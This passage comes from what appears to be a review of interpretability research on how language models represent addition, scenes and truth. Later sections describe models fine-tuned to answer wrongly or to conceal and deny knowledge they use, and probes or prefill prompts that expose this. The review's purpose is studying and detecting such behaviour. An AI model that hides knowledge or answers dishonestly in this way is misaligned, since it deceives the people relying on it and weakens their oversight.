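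The gains from the internals are modest. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that lists decision trees consistent with the ten examples and takes a vote among them. It uses no internals, but it has the advantage of being designed for rules that are decision trees. Its accuracy was 77.1 per cent for models without explanations and 78.5 per cent for models with false ones, about the same as the agent with gradients. The internals were more useful for identifying the fields, where the program's F1 was 68.0. Finding the exact thresholds remained difficult, and every method's accuracy was close to 60 per cent when the rule had four fields.

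The autoencoder may have failed partly because Zhong and colleagues used existing autoencoders made for the original Gemma 2, which may lack features for a rule that the model learned later. Another AI agent tried 78 variants over about 25 hours, including more ways of using autoencoder features, and found only small improvements on relevance patching.

The planted rule is also a weaker kind of ground truth than a compiled program. Each model follows its rule in at least 95 per cent of cases, but Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the model contains a decision tree. Pando can show whether a tool helps find the rule that describes a model's behaviour, but not whether the tool finds the mechanism behind that behaviour.

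### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Scoring a circuit against a planted one assumes that the planted circuit is the right answer. Results from Geng and colleagues make this doubtful. In one InterpBench task, the planted circuit gave the network's answer 97.78 per cent of the time, while EAP-IG found 30 different circuits of the same size that averaged 100 per cent. The circuits may differ only in a few unimportant connections, but reproducing the network's answers is not enough to single out the planted one.

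*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from 2025 that suggest the problem is general. Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search systematically and found several circuits, and several algorithms, that passed the same tests.

Suppose a network computes its answer twice, in separate groups of neurons, and adds the results. If the sign of the total decides the answer, either group alone gives the network's answer on every input, so there are at least two circuits of minimal size. Neither fully describes the network, which uses both.

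In the second case, a single circuit can be interpreted in two ways, and nothing in the circuit determines which is right. Suppose a neuron is active exactly when both of its inputs are active. If "active" stands for true, the neuron computes "a and b". If "active" stands for false, it computes "a or b", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false.

Méloux and colleagues' conclusion depends on their assumption that any circuit or algorithm that passes the tests is a candidate explanation, with no further requirement to choose between them. Some of the rivals may also be compatible. For example, two competing accounts of networks that combine permutations both had experimental support, and Wu and colleagues later showed that each described part of the same structure. We can't tell from small networks whether larger ones have fewer rival explanations, because they must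 do more things at once, or more, because they have more spare components.

*Causal abstraction* is a standard way of testing whether a network implements an algorithm. The researcher chooses a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables. The network passes if changing a variable through the mapping always has the same effect on the output as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as necessary, almost any network can pass the test for almost any algorithm.

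The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations. The test then becomes too lenient because a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself. To change a variable, the mapping only has to find other activations from which the later layers produce the required output. The mapping therefore computes the algorithm, and the network only has to distinguish the inputs and be able to produce each output.

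This resembles the problem of a powerful probe that computes the board from the list of moves, but it is more serious because the test includes interventions. A successful intervention is good evidence only if the mapping is simple enough that the intervention could easily have failed. The Othello edits that add one fixed direction per square meet this condition fairly well.

Limiting the mapping assumes that the network stores its variables in a correspondingly simple form. If that assumption is wrong, the test can reject the right algorithm, much as linear probes for black and white discs failed to recover the board state in Othello-GPT.

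## How far the lessons carry over to natural data

The networks people most want to understand learned from text, images or measurements that no known rule generated. A finding from a synthetic domain might carry over to these networks, for instance that networks add numbers on a circle. Even if the findings do not carry over, a method or a warning might, such as the warning that a network may not use information a probe can read from it.

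### What changes outside synthetic domains

An Othello position consists of 64 squares, so researchers know which quantities to look for and when their list is complete, but nobody has such a list for a newspaper article. This mainly weakens comparisons between a readout and the network, because a probe can find only what someone thought to label. Even with sparse autoencoders, people have to interpret the features. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and images of it, and when the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature clearly affects the output, but such an extreme edit is weaker evidence of what it does at normal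 strength. Without a list of what the model represents, nobody can calculate how much the autoencoder missed.

The rules of a game also let researchers compute the true state for any input, including inputs they invent. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) treats probing as a test of whether a network represents the hidden variables of the process that generated its data. Jin and Rinard could draw strong conclusions about a simulated grid world because they had an exact model of that process. For ordinary prose, the labels usually come from human annotators, so a mismatch between network and label may be the annotator's mistake, which weakens the comparison between the network and the world.

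Text also records what people believe, true or false. If enough people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a network that predicts text well should sometimes predict it too. Its representation could then match the text rather than the world, and a probe trained on true and false statements might detect only what people commonly assert. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues that in many contexts we should expect a system to track the truth because doing so serves its other goals, but that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. This also affects comparisons between network and world, because researchers must first decide whether "the world" means the facts or what people write about them.

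Model size matters mostly when comparing a readout with the network. The six-billion-parameter model GPT-J has over 440,000 neurons, too many to edit one at a time, so researchers estimate the effects of most edits from gradients. Larger networks also have more room for spare copies of the same information. Geng and colleagues found that the scores people use to choose between circuits are unreliable in pretrained language models.

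### Addition in language models

Arithmetic is a natural task for which researchers can still check the true answer. We don't yet know whether language models use the algorithms found in small networks.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent correctly. Their activations for a number a roughly fit the formula

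h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a matrix chosen to give the best fit. Each period T places the numbers on a circle, and the term a stretches the circles into a kind of helix. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, and period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum, replaced the activations for the first number with the helix formula's values for a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the different number's real activations and 6.13 when they used a general-purpose compression with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just any data. The helix did worse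 than the compression on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the models may also represent numbers in other ways.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads carry the helices for both numbers, a and b, to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into the answer. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, which distinguishes the clock from its rivals. The pizza algorithm also ends with waves in a + b, so finding a helix for the sum establishes the format of the result without showing how the network computed it.

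Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, give a different account of some of the same models. For each of the four arithmetic operations, they looked at the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama3-8B. One neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the right answer, 158, along with those of many wrong ones. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to a certain range of inputs. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics", in which many weak rules together favour the right answer. It resembles the collection of local rules in Othello-GPT.

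Ninety-one per cent of the neurons matched at least one type of heuristic. A neuron counted as a match if the overlap between the prompts that activated it most and the prompts to which the heuristic applies met a threshold of 0.6, so the figure depends partly on how many types were on the list. The interventions are better evidence. Disabling the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the prompts to which that heuristic applies by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and reduced it less on other prompts.

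The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Prompts the model got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average than prompts it got right. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was only slightly larger for the prompts it got right.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a simple rule, and its response is also a wave with period 2. The remaining dispute is whether such neurons work together as parts of an algorithm or only add separate contributions to the output.

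### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14, as it would for ordinary numbers, and then converting 14 into February in later layers. Based on the small networks, the obvious guess would have been addition modulo 12 on a circle of months. Earlier researchers had found that language models do arrange months and weekdays in a circle, but Llama-3.1-8B does not use it for this addition.

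Both methods give the right month, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. To find out, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activations from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. For a sum of 14, the model should output 2 if the copied activations hold the result modulo 12, and 14 if they hold the ordinary sum. The edited model gave the ordinary sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never gave a month. It also distinguished questions whose sums were 9 and 21, although both lead to September. Copying in the opposite direction, from 6 + 8 to a question about months, made the model answer February.

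Feucht and colleagues chose what to copy by training a linear map to find a few directions (at most 16) that carry the relevant information. Such a search could find directions that just happen to produce the desired output. They therefore also trained probes, using only ordinary addition, to detect waves in the sum, and used these probes to change the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. This worked, which is strong evidence because the probes had never been fitted to those questions. But the edits had to be ten times the natural size, which they take as a sign that these waves may not fully control the later layers.

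Addition at the key layer depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while disabling all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, their outputs add up to a vector whose angle encodes the sum for that period. At least in this layer, this looks more like a coordinated algorithm than a set of independent contributions to the answer.

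The neurons also provide evidence about the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. In Llama, each neuron multiplies two quantities computed from its input. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one quantity from the starting point and the other from the number of steps. One neuron, for example, combines a signal for hours divisible by 5 with a signal for steps that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Multiplying a term that depends on one number by a term that depends on the other is close to the second step of the clock. In ordinary addition, however, both quantities depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons, so the neurons provide less clear evidence there.

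Llama represents numbers with waves, as the small networks trained on modular arithmetic do, but the periods of its waves suit decimal numbers rather than the modulus of the problem. The model did badly when Feucht and colleagues asked it directly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24. They studied only one model and did not explain how it converts 14 into February.

That conversion causes some of the errors. When the model answered a question about months wrongly, copying its activations into an ordinary sum still gave the correct total in 63 per cent of cases. For example, the correct total for twenty months after October is 30, and the model could compute 30 and then output the wrong month. The chess networks' illegal moves were ambiguous because nobody had shown whether the networks used the board that the probe read. Here the copied activations controlled the output of a second task, which is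 better evidence that the intermediate value was right and a later step failed.

### Patterns that come from the text

Researchers identified the clock in small networks partly from a few strong frequencies in the embeddings. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that such frequencies are much weaker evidence of the clock in networks trained on text. The number embeddings of every language model they examined had strong frequencies at periods 2, 5 and 10, but so did a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

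People write round numbers more often than others, so a count of how often each number appears in text rises at every multiple of ten and has a strong frequency component at period 10. But the count cannot be used to add, and it does not distinguish a number that ends in 3 from one that ends in 7 if both endings are about equally common.

Fu and colleagues then trained several kinds of network with about 300 million parameters on the same text, and used linear probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 for remainders modulo 10. An LSTM stayed at chance, even though the period-10 frequency in its embeddings was stronger than in the transformer's. The LSTM's average embeddings for different last digits were far apart, but embeddings for numbers sharing a last digit varied even more along those directions,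 so the groups overlapped.

In another experiment, researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number normally occurs. The frequencies in the transformer's embeddings hardly changed, but the probe's score fell to chance. The frequencies therefore came from how often each number occurs, while the remainders the probe could read depended on the contexts in which numbers appear. In modular arithmetic experiments, researchers choose the training examples and can include each pair equally often, so uneven counts cannot produce the frequencies.

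Maps of the world raise a similar problem. Gurnee and Tegmark argued in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) that linear probes can recover the locations of places and the dates of events from a language model's activations. Fu and colleagues cite later work by Karkada and colleagues (2026), who found the same kind of geometry for months, years and locations in word2vec. Word2vec is much simpler than a language model and gives each word a single vector based on the words near it. Karkada and colleagues attribute the geometry to a regularity in how often words occur together. A network could therefore acquire a map because nearby places appear in similar texts, without using the map to work out a direction or a distance.

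Researchers can check a map decoded from a language model's activations against true coordinates, but it is harder to check whether the map matches what the model represents. Reno lies west of Los Angeles, but many people assume the opposite because Nevada is east of California. If a model has learned this mistake, a faithful probe should place Reno too far east, but a probe trained on true longitudes is penalized for doing so. Training the probe on other cities would help, but only editing the activations could show whether the model uses the decoded location. An experimenter could change Reno's location in the activations and check whether the model's answers about directions and distances change accordingly.

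Feucht and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers had done very little to establish the causal role of such geometry. Their own result is a reason for caution. Probes found the circle of months at the word "August" in every layer they tested. At the last token, where the model does the addition, the circle for the answer did not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had computed the sum at layer 18. The model may use the circle for something other than addition, though addition is the use that the geometry most obviously suggests.

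### Reading a described scene

A short passage can describe a small world with a known state. If it states that Greg is a nurse and lives in Peru, those facts are true in that world whether or not Greg exists. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used this idea to probe language models for the contents of beakers after a series of instructions. The probe read each beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that had introduced that beaker.

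Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, made such readouts more general. Their passages describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food, so a complete readout has six facts. The method works in two stages:

1. Linear probes check the activations at each word for a name, a country, an occupation or a food.
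2. For each country, occupation or food, the method picks the name to which the network has most strongly linked it.

The second stage depends on a part of the activations that marks which words belong together. Feng and colleagues found it by removing the links from a passage, so that the model could only guess which person lived where, and looking for changes to the activations that restored the right answers. They needed about 50 of the 5,120 dimensions. When they swapped the values in these dimensions between two people, the model answered as if the people had exchanged countries, so the model uses the links that the method reads.

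Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on passages written to a simple template, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They also tried to make the model answer wrongly, in one test by putting the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the passage, and in another by fine-tuning the model to give wrong answers about Spanish passages. The first number in each cell is the share of passages with all six facts right. The second is the average overlap between the predicted and true facts, calculated as the number of facts in both lists divided by the number in either.

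| Passages | Model's own answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.40 / 0.78 | 0.26 / 0.78 |
| Template, with the instruction | 0.07 / 0.49 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Stories, with the instruction | 0.04 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Spanish, with the instruction | 0.06 / 0.51 | 0.24 / 0.76 |
| Spanish, after fine-tuning | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.68 |

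When the model answers honestly, asking it works at least as well as probing it. The probes are useful when the model doesn't answer honestly, because their scores hardly change under the misleading instruction.

Feng and colleagues call the probes' readouts faithful, meaning faithful to the passage. In the notation used for the Othello square D5, the table compares R with W, the scene as described. The chess networks followed the same pattern, with the probe showing the right board while the network made an illegal move. The probes may be reading facts that the model represents correctly and then contradicts, or facts that play no part in the wrong answer.

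The first explanation is more plausible here than in chess. When a passage mentions two people, the natural "opposite" of the right country is the other person's country, and the model has to represent who lives where to give that answer. The swapping experiment also shows that the links affect ordinary answers. But Feng and colleagues do not report repeating it under the misleading instruction or after the fine-tuning, where R and the output differ.

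A test of gender bias provides some evidence that the probes can reflect the model's own errors. The passages stated the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female occupations. Both the model's answers and the links read out by the probes were less accurate when a passage contradicted the stereotype, although the links were less biased. The bias therefore seems to affect how the model represents the scene as well as how it answers. A readout that always gave the truth would have hidden the bias in the representation.

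The method's probes can only choose from fixed lists of 14 to 60 values, and the links become hard to read with more than two people. Scenes that change are even harder to read. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-70B on descriptions of seven boxes whose contents change. Its probes could not consistently recover the contents of all the boxes from the last token, whereas Othello-GPT's activations at the latest move contain the whole board.

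One likely reason is that Othello-GPT needs the whole board to predict which moves are legal, while a question about one box depends on only a few earlier sentences. A language model can look back at those sentences when the question comes. Its state may be spread over many words or computed only on demand, so a low score at the last token would not mean that the model cannot track the boxes. High scores can also mislead. If a text mentions 21 objects and a box holds three of them, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is right 86 per cent of the time.

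### Planting an error in a language model

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues created a synthetic gap between truth and output in natural models. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 36 + 48 = 84 and accepts 36 + 48 = 94.

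Researchers trained linear probes only on prompts with Alice, where the model's answer matches the true answer, so a probe could have learned to read either one. The model was trained to make errors on prompts with Bob, so researchers can use those prompts to check whether the probe matches the truth or the trained error. *MetaOthello* used a similar idea, with lists of moves that lead to different boards in different games.

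In the middle layers, the probes mostly continued to give the true answer. In later layers, they sometimes switched to Bob's. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer, using only prompts like those in its training data. They measured success by how much of the gap between a bad and a good probe the method closed:

share recovered = (A − A_bad) / (A_good − A_bad).

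A is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in A between the bad probe, which was trained on Bob's labels, and the good probe, which was trained on the truth. In a second test, the probe was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. Its A was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the bad probe and 0.87 for the good one, and it recovered 75 per cent of the gap. This test is closer to how people would want to use such a probe, since they could check the easy questions themselves and would need help with the hard ones.

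These results make it harder to assign the network a single value N. On a prompt with Bob, the network contains the true answer in its middle layers and the wrong one near its output. A probe for either answer could be faithful to part of the computation, so a claim about what the model represents has to specify the layer, as in Othello.

Bob's rule for addition may also make the truth unusually easy to find, because a model has to work out the correct sum before it can raise the first digit. Other rules do not require the correct answer first. For example, when the question is whether one sentence implies another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "not". A simple probe still recovered 83 per cent of the gap on the hard questions of this kind, compared with 74 per cent for addition, so the need to compute the truth first cannot fully explain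 the probe's success.

A more important difference between planted and natural errors is when the model learns them. The models learned to answer questions before they learned to imitate Bob, and brief fine-tuning may leave most of the original computation in place. A model that picked up a false belief from its original training text may contain no true answer for a probe to find. The results also depend on how the questions are worded. When Mallen and colleagues phrased the questions to one model, Mistral 7B, in many different ways, the average share recovered by their methods fell from 63 to 41 per cent, and the share recovered by one method that needs no labels fell from 67 per cent to about zero.

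Later studies hid a fact in the model instead of a mistake. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word both with interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, and without access to the model's internals. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the same group trained models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the fact that the user is a woman, while denying that they had it. The most effective way to reveal it in every setting was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so researchers should always compare a successful readout with the results of prompting the model well.

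### Partly known worlds

Science is another middle ground, where people know some of the true answers and want to learn the rest. Lemos and colleagues recovered a law and masses for the solar system and could check them against the established ones. Tan and colleagues, who used robot recordings, had less to check their results against.

Models of proteins, genomes and cells are mostly in the second position. If a readout from a protein model implies that two parts of a molecule touch, a laboratory can test this by measuring the structure. A match shows that the readout is true in that case. To find out whether it is faithful, researchers still have to intervene in the model, because a probe trained on measured structures may have learned the relation from those structures rather than from the model. Laboratories also don't choose which proteins to measure at random, so a readout that works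 on well-studied families may fail on unusual ones. A fair test would hold back whole families, much as Li and colleagues held back every Othello game with a certain opening.

### Arguments for and against transfer

Researchers choose small domains partly because they expect to be able to solve them, and this affects what they find. Training on random Othello games rewards a network only for tracking every square. Probes did worse on the network trained on championship games, which also had to predict which moves experts prefer. Training on text rewards a network for many things, so a state encoded in one vector as cleanly as the Othello board may be the exception. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models combine simple heuristics with more sophisticated mechanisms, so that even a correct account of one mechanism may explain only part of how a model does a task.

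The choice of questions creates a second bias. In a domain with known answers, researchers look for quantities they already understand and can tell when a probe has failed. The most valuable readouts from natural models would concern things that nobody knows. The drop from 89 to 75 per cent that Mallen and colleagues found on harder questions gives some idea of how much worse probes might perform there, but people could look up the answers to even the hardest of those questions.

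If a method fails where the answers are known, we have no reason to trust it where they are unknown. Suppose a board probe shows a legal position while the network makes an illegal move. Its users then need a reason to expect better from a similar probe for a language model's intentions, and the suggestion that it might work better at scale is not enough without evidence. There are exceptions, because a small test can be unfair to a method, as the Pando experiment may have been to sparse autoencoders.

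Passing a small test provides much less assurance. Looking for strong frequencies helped reveal a real algorithm in networks trained on modular addition, but the same frequencies appear in counts of how often numbers occur in text. The method was sound where researchers controlled the data, but needed a new control for other data. Copying activations between tasks carried over better because Feucht and colleagues could predict a different output for each hypothesis and check the result directly.

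Findings carry over least well, because they depend on the data and the task as well as the type of network. Llama uses waves to add, but their periods suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar. Warnings carry over more easily. A single network that contains a readable quantity without using it shows that a high probe score does not prove use, whatever the size of the network. How often this happens is a separate finding, and the rate in small chess networks is a poor guide to the rate in a language model.
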